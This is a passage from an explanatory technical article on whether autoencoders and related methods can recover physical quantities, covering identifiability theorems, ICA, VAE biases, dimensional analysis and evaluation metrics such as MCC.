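Someone with real data must choose a network without knowing the true factors. Locatello and colleagues found no consistent relation between the scores and anything computable from the images alone, including reconstruction error. They also chose a setting using the true factors and compared a network trained with it to a randomly chosen one. The network with the chosen setting did at least as well in 80.7% of trials on the data set used to choose the setting, but in only 59.3% on a different one.

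Most of the methods also failed to make the latent values that researchers use independent of each other. During training, a VAE samples codes from the encoder's distributions, and the penalties reduced the correlation between the latent variables in these samples. But researchers normally use the means of the distributions as the code, and stronger penalties generally made the means more correlated. The one clear exception was a method that penalizes correlation between the means directly.

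These results cover one architecture and the methods of 2018, but if a scientist trains a single VAE and reports a latent variable that resembles a physical quantity, that finding still depends partly on the random seed.

### Using time or setting

The map in the table preserves one particular distribution. Suppose the engineer runs a second campaign in which most speeds are close to 100 meters per second. If we apply the same map to these runs, the rotation mixes a speed coordinate that is no longer Gaussian with the angle's coordinate. By the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, the resulting false variables are dependent, although they were independent in the first campaign. The true speed and angle are independent in both campaigns.

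This is the idea behind methods that use an auxiliary variable, such as a time stamp, a class label or an experiment number. They assume that the factors are independent at each fixed value of the auxiliary variable, and that their distributions differ enough between values. Some differences don't help: for example, if the second campaign only shifted the speed's bell curve without changing its width, the rotated variables would stay independent.

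Time can do the same work in a single recording. Hyvärinen, in *Publications*, lists two such methods, from 2016 and 2017, that rely on the temporal structure of the sources. To see how it helps, let $a(t)$ and $b(t)$ be independent Gaussian signals with variance 1, and let $\rho_a(\tau)$ and $\rho_b(\tau)$ be the correlation of each with itself after a delay $\tau$. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives $u_1 = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and $u_2 = (a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, which are independent at any one moment. Across a delay, however,

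$$\mathbb{E}\left[u_1(t)\,u_2(t+\tau)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\rho_a(\tau) - \rho_b(\tau)\right)$$

When two signals are mixed and one varies more slowly than the other, the time-delayed correlation between the mixtures is nonzero, which shows that they are still mixed. Two signals with identical correlations over time could not be separated using the delay.

The independence assumption suits separate causes, such as a drifting temperature and an unrelated vibration, but not the state variables of one mechanical system. A pendulum's angular velocity determines how its angle changes, so the two are dependent across time even if the latent variables recover them perfectly.

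### Restricting the mixing function

Linear ICA works because it allows only matrices, so another option is to allow only some curved mixing functions. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) proposed that each factor should influence the observation in its own way. Mathematically, if two factors change slightly, one at a time, the resulting changes in the observation must be orthogonal:

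$$\left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_i}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = 0 \qquad \text{for } i \neq j$$

For images, this means that multiplying the two changes pixel by pixel and adding up the products gives zero. Moving a white square to the right adds white pixels on its right edge and removes them on its left, while enlarging it adds white pixels on both edges. The products cancel, so position and size satisfy the condition. The two angles of a double pendulum usually do not, because turning the upper arm also moves the lower arm, so both angles change the lower arm's pixels.

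The condition also depends on what the camera records. For the single pendulum, Chen and colleagues used pairs of frames, a short time $\tau$ apart. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the arm's angles in the two frames, and $\omega = (\theta_2-\theta_1)/\tau$ the angular velocity. A small turn of the arm changes a frame by about the same amount wherever the arm is, so the squared change in the pair of frames is proportional to

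$$d\theta_1^2 + d\theta_2^2 \;=\; 2\,d\theta_1^2 + 2\tau\,d\theta_1\,d\omega + \tau^2 d\omega^2$$

Because of the middle term on the right, the angle in the first frame and the angular velocity are not orthogonal. If we instead use the angle halfway between the frames, $m = (\theta_1+\theta_2)/2$, the squared change becomes $2\,dm^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\tau^2 d\omega^2$, so $m$ and $\omega$ are orthogonal. But $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are also orthogonal, since each affects only its own frame. Orthogonality therefore rules out some pairs of variables but does not identify a unique one.

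Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, prove that the latent factors are unique up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each under either of two sets of assumptions. One includes the assumptions of linear ICA, that the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian. The other allows dependent factors but requires them to have bounded ranges and every combination of their values to occur. The proofs also need a technical condition, that varying several factors together reveals nothing about the directions of their effects that varying them one at a time does not.

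Simon and colleagues use a ball on a field to illustrate the requirement that every value of one variable can occur with every value of the other. The ball's position can be described by $x$ and $y$ or by its distance and direction from the center, and both pairs are orthogonal. On a rectangular field, every $x$ can occur with every $y$, but the greatest distances occur only toward the corners, so the requirement favors $x$ and $y$. On a round field, distance and direction combine freely instead, although direction is undefined at the center. The preferred variables thus depend on the shape of the field as well as on the ball. For the pendulum, the angles in consecutive frames are nearly equal and cannot combine freely, so the requirement favors the midpoint angle and the angular velocity. Even these do not meet the requirement if the energy is limited, because large angles and high speeds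 then never occur together.

To test the theory, Simon and colleagues trained 720 invertible networks on artificial data with three, six or nine factors, half of them with a penalty on non-orthogonal effects. All fitted the data equally well. The networks without the penalty consistently failed to recover the factors, while those with it often recovered them almost perfectly, whether or not the factors were dependent. The data were designed to satisfy the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but does not show how often real measurements satisfy those assumptions.

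The same idea may explain why VAEs separate factors. Simon and colleagues cite earlier proofs that the encoder's axis-aligned Gaussian distributions push the decoder toward giving the latent variables orthogonal effects on its output. When they replaced those Gaussians with more flexible distributions in a β-VAE, a standard disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on images of colored three-dimensional shapes, and from 0.19 to 0.10 on flat shapes. They present their result as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The result is compatible with the theorem of Locatello and colleagues, which rules out disentanglement only for methods with no built-in preference, because favoring orthogonality is such a preference.

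### The same code every time, or the right one?

Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, separate two properties that earlier work had often treated as one. Statistical identifiability means that independent trainings give the same code up to a simple transformation. Structural identifiability means that training recovers the particular variables that generated the data, again up to a simple transformation. Let $e$ and $e'$ be the encoders from any two perfect trainings, $u$ the true variables and $\varepsilon$ a tolerance. The two properties require, for some allowed transformation $T$,

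$$\|e - T\circ e'\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{(statistical)}, \qquad \|T\circ e - u\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{(structural)}$$

where the double bars denote the largest difference over the data. Codes that always match the truth must also match each other, up to a larger tolerance, but codes can match each other and all be wrong. Nelson and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to data from a curve. Everyone who does so gets the same slope, although no straight line produced the data. The amplitudes of PCA are likewise reproducible without having to be physical.

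Their main theorem concerns agreement between trainings and needs no assumption about the true variables. It requires a decoder $d$ that nearly preserves distances, so that for any two nearby codes $z$ and $z'$

$$\frac{1}{1+L}\,\|z-z'\| \;\le\; \|d(z)-d(z')\| \;\le\; (1+L)\,\|z-z'\|$$

If perfect training always leads to the same outputs, then the codes from any two trainings agree up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

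$$\varepsilon = c_D\sqrt{2L+L^2}\;\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the diameter of the region the codes occupy, and $c_D$ is a constant that depends on the number of latent variables.

The proof combines one decoder with the inverse of the other, which maps the codes of one network to those of the other. Each decoder distorts distances by a factor of at most $1+L$, so the combination distorts them by at most $(1+L)^2 = 1 + (2L + L^2)$. By a known theorem, any map that almost preserves distances is close to one that preserves them exactly, and such exact maps consist of rotations, reflections and shifts. The argument excludes bent codes because bending changes distances. For example, $v = \omega + c\sin\theta$ cannot replace the pendulum's $\omega$ in a distance-preserving code. The argument requires the codes to fill a convex region, so it does not cover a wheel's angle stored as a point on a circle.

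The bound is very loose. For three latent variables, $c_D$ is about 18.8. If a decoder distorts distances by 1% ($L = 0.01$), the bound on the error is 2.7 times the diameter of the latent region, so it guarantees nothing. The bound falls below the diameter only when the distortion is less than about 0.14%. The theorem is therefore better evidence that preserving distances helps than of how much it helps in a real network.

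Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of autoencoders on handwritten digits. The closer the decoders came to preserving distances, the better the two latent codes matched after one was rotated to fit the other as closely as possible, even though the autoencoders reconstructed the digits imperfectly.

#### ICA after training

A rotation still mixes every latent variable, so Nelson and colleagues whiten the finished code and then apply ICA to select one set of axes. They prove that the codes from two training runs then agree up to the order and sign of the latent variables, with a somewhat different error. ICA must converge to a clear optimum, which it cannot do if the codes look Gaussian in every direction. A plain autoencoder may therefore be a better starting point than a VAE, whose prior pushes the codes toward a Gaussian shape.

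They tested the method on pairs of existing networks that had the same design but were trained separately. ICA removed between 25% and 59% of the mismatch that the best rotation could remove when fitted using both codes. The lowest figure came from a language model and the highest from a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden parts of an image. ICA therefore made the axes more reproducible across trainings, but not identical.

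Structural identifiability requires stronger assumptions. The true factors must be independent and non-Gaussian, the autoencoder must reconstruct perfectly, and the process that generates the data must itself nearly preserve distances. The last condition is hard to meet in physics. It requires every factor, once scaled to variance 1, to change the measurement by about the same amount, so a parameter with a weak effect on the flow would violate it.

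Nelson and colleagues trained plain autoencoders on four image data sets with known factors, varying only the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and applied ICA to the codes. The scores below measure the extent to which each latent variable depends on only one factor, and 1 is best. QLAE is an autoencoder whose latent variables can take only a limited set of values.

| Data set | Autoencoder | Autoencoder + ICA | β-VAE | QLAE |
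|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D (simple rendered shapes) | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Falcor3D (rendered living room) | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Isaac3D (rendered kitchen) | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| MPI3D (photographs of a robot arm) | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.61 |

ICA more than doubled the score on Shapes3D and nearly doubled it on Falcor3D, with little extra computation. It brought the score close to or above the β-VAE's on all three rendered data sets. But it made almost no difference on the only data set of real photographs, and QLAE did at least as well as ICA on every data set. The researchers used the true factors to choose the weight decay, so the scores show the best case rather than what someone without those factors would get.

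Their last experiment used OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder trained on microscope images of cells. Cells on different plates look different for technical reasons, which can hide the effect of switching off a gene. They trained a classifier on 80% of the plates to tell altered cells from untreated ones, then tested it on the other plates. The score is the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

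| Gene | Original code | Whitened | Whitened + ICA | Whitened + random rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CYP11B1 | 0.663 | 0.692 | 0.709 | 0.678 |
| EIF3H | 0.682 | 0.724 | 0.749 | 0.725 |
| HCK | 0.670 | 0.693 | 0.711 | 0.668 |
| MTOR | 0.663 | 0.690 | 0.705 | 0.679 |
| PLK1 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.815 | 0.792 |
| SRC | 0.660 | 0.694 | 0.706 | 0.676 |

The four codes are invertible linear transformations of one another, so they hold the same information. The choice of axes can still affect the classifier because its decision trees split on one latent variable at a time. ICA gave the best score for every gene, and the comparison with the random rotation shows that its choice of axes mattered. However, whitening alone accounts for more than half of the gain over the original code in every row. Information about the altered gene was also more concentrated in the most useful quarter of the latent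 variables after ICA. These results are good evidence that the new axes are more useful on new plates, but weaker evidence that they separate biology from technical effects, because nobody matched any latent variable to a named biological process.

### Which assumptions can a scientist check?

Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about distances is difficult to test, and Simon and colleagues treat orthogonality as a definition of a meaningful factor that need not be verified in each data set. Partial checks are nevertheless possible, especially with a simulator:

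| Assumption | Possible check | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The factors are independent | Compare the recorded values of known parameters | Any factor that nobody recorded |
| At most one factor is Gaussian | Repeat ICA on random halves of the data and see whether the axes stay put | Whether stable axes are the true factors |
| Distributions differ between settings | Compare the codes from different campaigns | Whether the factors are independent within each campaign |
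| Effects are orthogonal | Change each simulation parameter slightly and multiply the resulting changes | Factors outside the simulator's list |
| All combinations occur | Plot known parameters against each other | Gaps that involve unrecorded factors |
| The decoder preserves distances | Compute its derivatives at many codes | The worst case between those codes |

Agreement between training runs is easier to test than any of these, because one can train the network several times and align the codes. This measures statistical identifiability directly, without relying on the theorem. Independence among the learned latent variables is also easy to measure, but it is weak evidence that they are the true factors, because Darmois's construction can produce independent variables that mix the true factors.

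A scientist who controls the experiment can satisfy several of the assumptions by drawing the parameters independently over their full ranges. This works only for physical parameters, not for physical responses. Lift and drag, for example, are responses that both depend on the angle of attack, so they are normally statistically dependent however carefully the engineer chooses the runs. A method that requires independent latent variables therefore cannot be expected to return them as a pair.

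## What else pulls a learned code away from the quantities scientists use?

A code can also lack physical quantities because of how the loss weighs errors, what the instruments record, or which cases the scientist simulates. These problems would remain even if every training run produced the same code.

### The loss counts variance

Squared error adds up over every pixel or grid point, so a network can leave out a quantity that changes the field only slightly, or only in a few places, and lose little accuracy. In POD, leaving out a mode raises the mean squared error by exactly that mode's variance. Suppose the angle of attack accounts for 99% of the variance in a set of flow fields and the roughness of the wing for 1%. A code that leaves out roughness still captures 99% of the variance, even if roughness is what the engineer wants to know.

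This is a likely reason why, in four trainings by Tognaccini and colleagues, a linear fit from the latent variables explained only 13% to 29% of the variance in airfoil thickness. They note that thickness changes the flow field comparatively little. *Reduced Representations of Rayleigh-Bénard Flows via Autoencoders* (2024) describes a similar difficulty with convection, where a fluid circulates between a warm lower plate and a cool upper one. The autoencoders began to reproduce the thickness of the boundary layer, the thin region next to each plate, only with about 500 latent variables.

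The weight each variable gets in the training error also depends on its units. Recording pressure in kilopascals instead of pascals divides its squared errors by a million, so a network trained on pressure and velocity together may keep different information, although the physics is the same. Scaling every channel to the same variance removes the effect of units, but it is still a choice about how much weight each channel gets.

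Climate scientists have long known this problem from PCA, which they call empirical orthogonal function analysis. Monahan, Fyfe and colleagues (2009), in *Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, illustrate it with a model of a jet stream whose wind speed at latitude $x$ and time $t$ is

$$u(x,t) = U(t)\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x_c(t))^2}{2\sigma_0^2}\right)$$

The strength $U$ and the position $x_c$ vary independently, and the width $\sigma_0$ is fixed. When the shifts are small compared with the width, this is approximately

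$$u \approx U e^{-x^2/2\sigma_0^2}\left(1 + \frac{x\,x_c}{\sigma_0^2}\right)$$

The second term is a pattern with opposite signs on the two sides of the jet, and its amplitude is the product $U x_c$. In the observed atmosphere, the jet's position fluctuates enough to make this pattern the leading principal component. Its amplitude changes with the jet's strength as well as its position, though a scientist might take it for the position alone.

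PCA can also combine events in distant places. Monahan and colleagues give an example with three pressure readings, which can represent the Atlantic ($x$), the Arctic ($y$) and the Pacific ($z$). The Atlantic and Pacific readings are independent with variance 1, and $y = -x - z$. The leading component is proportional to $x + z$ and accounts for 75% of the variance, and the other is proportional to $x - z$, so neither describes a single ocean. The example comes from a dispute over whether the Arctic Oscillation, a hemisphere-wide pressure pattern, is a real physical unit. Ambaum, Hoskins and Stephenson (2001), in *Arctic Oscillation or North Atlantic Oscillation?*, found that the more local North Atlantic pattern reflects correlations between its centers of action, but the Arctic pattern does not.

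Principal components must also be orthogonal, even when a system's natural patterns of motion are not. In another example from Monahan and colleagues, random forcing acts on a system of two variables. A disturbance keeps its direction as it decays only if it points along one of two lines. In one case, these lines are 70 degrees apart and the leading principal component lies 46 degrees from the nearer one. Monahan and colleagues also warn that a component with little variance may still matter for how the system evolves.

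When two components have nearly equal variance, even their order is unreliable. For example, two winter pressure patterns over the South Pacific differ by only about one percentage point in their share of the variance. In *Challenges and Alternatives to Empirical Orthogonal Functions for Earth System Data*, Shields, DeSantis and colleagues compared repeated simulations from four versions of climate models. After they removed the response to external forcing, the two patterns swapped places in 33% to 53% of cases, depending on the version.

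### Why VAEs line up with principal components

Trained VAEs often put separate factors on separate axes, although their bell-curve prior favors no particular axes. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, trace this to the noise the encoder adds during training.

The encoder adds independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma_j$ to each latent variable $j$. Let $c_j$ be the change in the decoder's output when that variable increases by one unit. Small noise then adds, on average,

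$$\sum_j \sigma_j^2\,\|c_j\|^2$$

to the squared error. The divergence term charges for precision through $-\log\sigma_j^2$, so for a given divergence the product of the $\sigma_j$ is roughly fixed. The network does best to give more precision to the variables with larger effects. Once it has done so, the remaining error depends on the product of the lengths $\|c_j\|$. Rotating the code changes these lengths but not the volume that the vectors $c_j$ span, and for a given volume the product is smallest when the vectors are orthogonal.

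Rolínek and colleagues give the example of a decoder with latent variables $x$ and $y$ and three outputs, $4x+y$, $-3x+y$ and $5x-y$. The effects of $x$ and $y$ on the outputs have squared lengths of 50 and 3. If the product $\sigma_x\sigma_y$ is fixed at $p$, the noise adds at least $2\sqrt{50\cdot 3}\,p \approx 24.5p$ to the error. Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the squared lengths to 30.5 and 22.5 and raises this minimum to $52.4p$. The two codes reconstruct equally well without noise, but the minimum error added by noise is more than twice as large for the rotated code. Rotating the original code by about 5 degrees instead would make the effects exactly orthogonal and lower the minimum to $23.2p$.

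The effect depends on the encoder's noise being independent across latent variables, a restriction designers probably adopted for convenience. On images of simple flat shapes, a β-VAE scored 0.33 out of 1 for separating the factors. When Rolínek and colleagues allowed correlated noise, the score fell to 0.12, close to the 0.09 of a plain autoencoder.

This preference helps a scientist only if the physical factors have roughly orthogonal effects of different sizes. If two orthogonal effects have the same size, every rotation of their axes gives the same loss, so the choice of axes is arbitrary, as it is for climate patterns with equal variance.

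In *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) tested whether benchmark images happen to suit VAEs in this way. They trained a β-VAE several times and picked the run that mixed the factors most and the run that separated them best. They then trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image, chosen to make the mixed code easier to decode than the separated one. The pattern did not change the factors themselves, such as object size and wall color. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum strength. The table gives the average separation score over ten random starts on colored three-dimensional shapes.

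| Method | Original images | Faint patterns | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| TC-β-VAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL (not a VAE) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Every VAE lost more than half its score, including SlowVAE, which also uses the order of images in time. PCL, which relies on time order without the VAE's noise, did not lose that much. On the flat shapes, even random noise lowered the β-VAE's score from 0.23 to 0.14. Zietlow and colleagues suggest that the noise hid factors with little variance, such as orientation.

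The faint patterns were designed to mislead VAEs, so the experiment does not show that real measurements would do so. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data have the convenient structure of the benchmarks. A high benchmark score is therefore weak evidence that a VAE will separate the factors in a new set of flow fields. Whether a VAE separates a factor may also depend on how complex the factor is. In more than 100,000 experiments reported in *Disentangling Granularity*, Chen, Xiang and Wang (2025) found that standard VAEs of this family tend to separate simple features, and that a method with an extra adjustable setting could also separate complex ones.

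### Quantities that appear only in combination

Some quantities cannot appear in any code because the data do not determine them. *Persistence-infectivity trade-offs in environmentally transmitted pathogens change population-level disease dynamics* (2018) gives the simple example of the line $y = (m_1 + m_2)x + b$, where no number of measurements can separate $m_1$ from $m_2$.

In fluid dynamics, the Reynolds number plays the part of the sum. For an incompressible flow past a cylinder it is

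$$Re = \frac{\rho U L}{\mu}$$

where $\rho$ is the fluid's density, $U$ the incoming speed, $L$ the cylinder's diameter and $\mu$ the viscosity. Water at 1 centimeter per second and air at 15 centimeters per second, flowing past the same one-centimeter cylinder, both have a Reynolds number of about 100. Engineers often store velocity as a multiple of the incoming speed and position as a multiple of the diameter. In that form the two flows are identical, and no network can tell which one was water.

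What a code can contain thus depends on what the data record:

| Recorded data | What the data can determine |
|---|---|
| Scaled velocity at scaled positions | $Re$ |
| Velocity in meters per second at scaled positions | $U$ and $\rho L/\mu$ |
| Velocity in meters per second at positions in meters | $U$, $L$ and $\mu/\rho$ |
| The same, plus pressure differences in pascals | All four quantities |

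The last row works because pressure differences scale with $\rho U^2$, which gives the density once the speed is known.

This is an example of Buckingham's theorem of 1914, by which the physics depends only on combinations of quantities whose units all cancel (Valorani, 2026, *The Algebra of Units*). Four quantities built from three units (mass, length and time) leave one such combination. Adding the speed of sound leaves two, which engineers normally take to be the Reynolds number and the Mach number, the ratio of the flow speed to the speed of sound. But the Mach number and the product of the Reynolds and Mach numbers would work equally well.

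Even when the data determine how many dimensionless combinations there are, they do not determine which ones to use. Bakarji, Callaham and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensionally Consistent Learning with Buckingham Pi*, choose the set that best collapses the data onto fewer dimensions. Valorani's method searches combinations with whole-number exponents and keeps only those built around a machine's own characteristic scales. On compressor data, it recovered the standard groups, including the Mach number, and fitted the performance map with an error below 0.01%. The filter on characteristic scales distinguishes the familiar groups from equivalent ones, and it reflects how engineers like to describe machines.

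Scientists with a simulator can find out in advance which parameter combinations matter. *On the Parameter Combinations That Matter and on Those That do Not* (2021) proposes changing all the parameters slightly around a reference case and analyzing the responses to separate meaningful combinations from redundant ones. *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability* (2024) applied this kind of analysis to a classic power-system model and found that the results agreed with the traditional algebra. It also notes that covering the parameter space of a large model may take a lot of computation.

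Checking the combinations also helps prevent mislabeling a latent variable. If an engineer varies only the viscosity, a latent variable that follows the Reynolds number will also follow the viscosity perfectly. Calling it "the viscosity" would be wrong as soon as someone changed the speed.

### Parameters that vary together

Quantities that the measurements could separate may still be impossible to tell apart in a particular dataset. If every thick airfoil in a database has a high Reynolds number and every thin airfoil has a low one, a single latent variable can describe both thickness and Reynolds number, and the data can't be used to determine which of the two changed the flow.

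Even a weak correlation between parameters can mix them in the learned variables. Suppose two parameters have orthogonal effects of equal size and a correlation of $r$. The principal components are their sum and their difference, with shares $(1+r)/2$ and $(1-r)/2$ of the variance. At a correlation of 0.1, the shares are 55% and 45%, and both components mix the parameters equally. If the effects differ in size, the mixing is weaker.

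A learned code can also mix a control parameter with the state of the system. Evangelou, Giovanis and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for the identification of phase-transitions in interacting agent-based systems*, simulated 12,000 agents, each with a single number as its state. The agents drift toward their common average while random noise disturbs them. This average is the order parameter, and it settles at a nonzero value below a critical noise strength of about 1.890 and at zero above it. Evangelou and colleagues used Diffusion Maps to find latent coordinates. This method derives them from the similarities between data points and has no decoder.

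Diffusion Maps gave one coordinate that matched the agents' average one-to-one when the data came from a single noise strength far from the transition. When the data combined 18 noise strengths, it gave two coordinates, and the noise strength varied along both. Better sampling would not fully remove this link, because the noise strength affects which averages the agents settle at.

An autoencoder that takes the two coordinates as input separated the noise strength from the average. It had to predict the noise strength from its first latent variable, and a penalty made its two latent variables vary in perpendicular directions. After training, the noise strength varied only along the first variable and the average only along the second. An equation learned for the second variable placed the phase transition at 1.837, within about 3% of the true value. The method needs the noise strength for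 every training example, so it works only when scientists have recorded the parameter that causes the mixing.

### Angles and other closed loops

One continuous latent variable cannot give every position of a wheel a unique value. Let $f(\theta)$ be the variable's value at angle $\theta$, and let $g(\theta) = f(\theta) - f(\theta + 180°)$ be the difference between opposite positions. Since $g$ is continuous and $g(\theta + 180°) = -g(\theta)$, it must be zero at some angle, where two opposite positions have the same code.

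An ordinary encoder is continuous, so it cannot avoid this. With only one latent variable, its code can at best follow the angle for most of the turn and then return quickly through all the earlier values. Frames in that last part share their codes with other frames, and the decoder reconstructs many of them incorrectly.

With two latent variables, the network can encode the angle as a point on a ring, for example as $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$. Together the two variables determine the angle, but neither one is the angle. If all angles are equally common, the best linear fit from both variables explains only $6/\pi^2$, or 61%, of the variance in the angle, so a scientist who relied on that figure would underrate a code that has lost no information.

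For a pendulum that can swing over the top, angular velocity joins the angle, and the states form a cylinder. A cylinder fits into the plane as a ring with some thickness, such as

$$z_1 = e^{\omega/\omega_0}\cos\theta, \qquad z_2 = e^{\omega/\omega_0}\sin\theta$$

where $\omega_0$ is a constant. The direction from the center gives the angle, and the distance gives the angular velocity. No other continuous two-variable code can do better. If one latent variable were the angular velocity itself, the other would have to label a full circle of angles at each velocity, which is impossible. Three latent variables, $\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$ and $\omega$, avoid the problem by using one more than the number of state variables.

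The VAE's prior is densest in the hole at the center of the ring, so the divergence term also pulls codes toward a region that corresponds to no state of the pendulum.

The angle of a pendulum that only swings back and forth stays within a limited range, so it doesn't have this problem. But the fraction of the swing completed, which together with the total energy determines the pendulum's state, returns to zero at the end of every period, so it is also circular. A planet's position along its orbit is circular in the same way. Monahan and colleagues point out that PCA describes an elliptical orbit by its long and short axes, and that a theory using only the long axis would describe the motion poorly. At most points along that axis, the planet could be moving in either direction.

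### Too few or too many latent variables

Della Pia and colleagues note that autoencoders have no built-in criterion for choosing the latent dimension. If the designer makes it too small, the network has to mix quantities. A linear autoencoder with one latent variable and two equally important factors can keep only a single weighted sum of them. A nonlinear one can keep more information by folding a line back and forth across the plane of the two factors. The latent variable is then the position along that line, which changes with both factors and has no simple relation to either.

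When a model has too many latent variables, the extra ones can be redundant. Tognaccini and colleagues trained autoencoders with two latent variables on flows that differed only in the angle of attack. In each of four trainings, the codes traced a curve in the plane and both variables changed along it, so counting the latent variables would give two quantities when only the angle of attack varied.

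Extra latent variables can also record features of the data that have nothing to do with physics. In *Weight-Space Physics*, Göbel, Ebelt and colleagues (2026) studied a lattice field theory, which describes a quantum field by its values on a grid of points. Two numbers, called couplings, define each version of the theory. A neural network called a normalizing flow can generate typical field configurations for given couplings. Göbel and colleagues compressed the 19,689 weights of each such network into 16 latent variables. Their dataset covered 361 pairs of couplings, so the physics varied in two dimensions.

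They estimated the dimension of each set of codes from distances between neighboring points, and also counted the principal components needed to capture 95% of the variance:

| Method | Estimated dimension | Components for 95% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| VAE | 4.88 | 14.8 |
| Autoencoder | 3.68 | 11.6 |
| PCA | 2.34 | 15 |
| JEPAWG, their own method | 2.01 | 2.0 |

They reduced every code to its five leading principal components before making the estimates, so no estimate could go far above five. The VAE's 4.88 may therefore be too low.

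At least part of the excess comes from how the 361 networks were made. They came from two source networks that Göbel and colleagues had trained separately, each covering half the range of one coupling. The weights jump at the boundary between the halves, although the physics changes smoothly there, and the autoencoder's codes fell into two clusters, one for each source network. This is reasonable for a method that has to reconstruct weights, because the weights depend heavily on the source network. Similarly, cell images can look different because they come from different plates.

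JEPAWG recovered the correct dimension, but it received the couplings during training, and the others did not. Its success is better evidence that this information helps than that the autoencoder failed at its own task. When Göbel and colleagues skipped a preprocessing step that gives equivalent networks the same weights, the autoencoder produced better generators than JEPAWG for new couplings that lay between those used in training, scoring 0.92 against 0.78 on a measure of sampling efficiency. The autoencoder's latent space was still not interpretable.

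### When the match is only partial

Several of these causes can act at once, and it may be hard to tell which are responsible. In *Learning Effective SDEs from Brownian Dynamics Simulations of Colloidal Particles*, Evangelou, Yeh and colleagues (2022) simulated 210 microscopic particles that an electric field pushes together into a crystal. They converted each arrangement into a smoothed map of particle density, from which Diffusion Maps found two coordinates. Specialists usually describe such crystals with three order parameters, which measure how spread out the particles are, how well their hexagonal arrangement aligns across the whole group, and how many of each particle's neighbors have hexagonal order.

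No pair of the three order parameters matched the two coordinates one-to-one, but condensed arrangements clearly tended to lie at the center of the plane and disordered, fluid-like ones farther out. The degree of condensation therefore corresponds roughly to distance from the center, which depends on both coordinates. The coordinates also cannot capture any kind of order that smoothing removes from the density maps, because arrangements with the same map have the same coordinates. Even so, equations that a network learned for the two coordinates reproduced the average path of new simulations and agreed qualitatively with laboratory recordings of 204 particles.

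## How is a code scored against known physical quantities?

Specialists could see the mismatch between the two Diffusion Maps coordinates and the order parameters of colloidal crystals only because they already had order parameters to compare with. Researchers testing a new training method often use a simulator because it supplies the true value of every physical quantity for every observation. They use several measures of how well a code agrees with those values, and these measures can give completely different scores for the same code.

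Let $a$ and $b$ be two physical quantities that vary independently, each following a standard bell curve, and suppose that an encoder returns

$$z_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

This code loses no information about the two quantities, because $a = (z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $b = (z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$, but each latent variable is an even mixture of them. Some measures give the code a perfect score and others give it zero. The measures also disagree about the code $(a^3, b)$, which keeps the quantities separate but distorts $a$.

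### Colored plots

The simplest check is to plot each observation at its position in the code and color the point by a known quantity. Coloring the mixed code by $a$ produces straight diagonal bands, which show that the code contains $a$ but that neither axis alone represents it.

Sonday, Haataja and Kevrekidis (2009), in *Coarse-graining the Dynamics of a Driven Interface*, used such plots on a simulated boundary between two magnetic domains. A magnetic field pushes the boundary forward while impurities collect on it and hold it back. An earlier model tracked only the number of impurities on the boundary. Diffusion Maps gave two coordinates. When Sonday and colleagues colored the points by the impurity count, the bands followed the first coordinate closely at high counts but slanted more and more at low counts, where the earlier model worked poorly. They proposed the boundary's roughness,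 computed from its shape alone, as a second quantity.

Colored plots can also reveal a shape that a formula would not capture. In the pendulum code of Zhang and colleagues, the angle changes around the center of the plot and the angular velocity changes with distance from the center. Their baseline code was broken into fragments.

But a plot gives no numerical score and can show only two or three latent variables at a time. Points drawn later hide those beneath them, so a code that maps two different angles to the same position can look smooth. And if $a$ and $b$ are strongly correlated, coloring by either gives nearly the same picture.

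### Correlation, one variable at a time

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each known quantity with a latent variable of its own and averages the correlations. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* (2026) defines it for quantities $s_1, \dots, s_d$ as

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{d}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left|\,\text{corr}\big(s_i,\, z_{\pi(i)}\big)\right|$$

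where $\pi$ runs over all ways of assigning a different latent variable to each quantity. The absolute value makes the sign irrelevant, and correlation ignores units and offsets.

In the mixed code, every latent variable has an absolute correlation of $1/\sqrt2$ with every quantity, so the MCC is about 0.71. This is the lowest score that any rotation of two independent, equally scaled quantities can get, so it does not indicate partial success. Rotating by an angle $\phi$ gives absolute correlations of $|\cos\phi|$ and $|\sin\phi|$, and the larger of these is never below $1/\sqrt2$. For four quantities mixed evenly, the MCC is 0.5.

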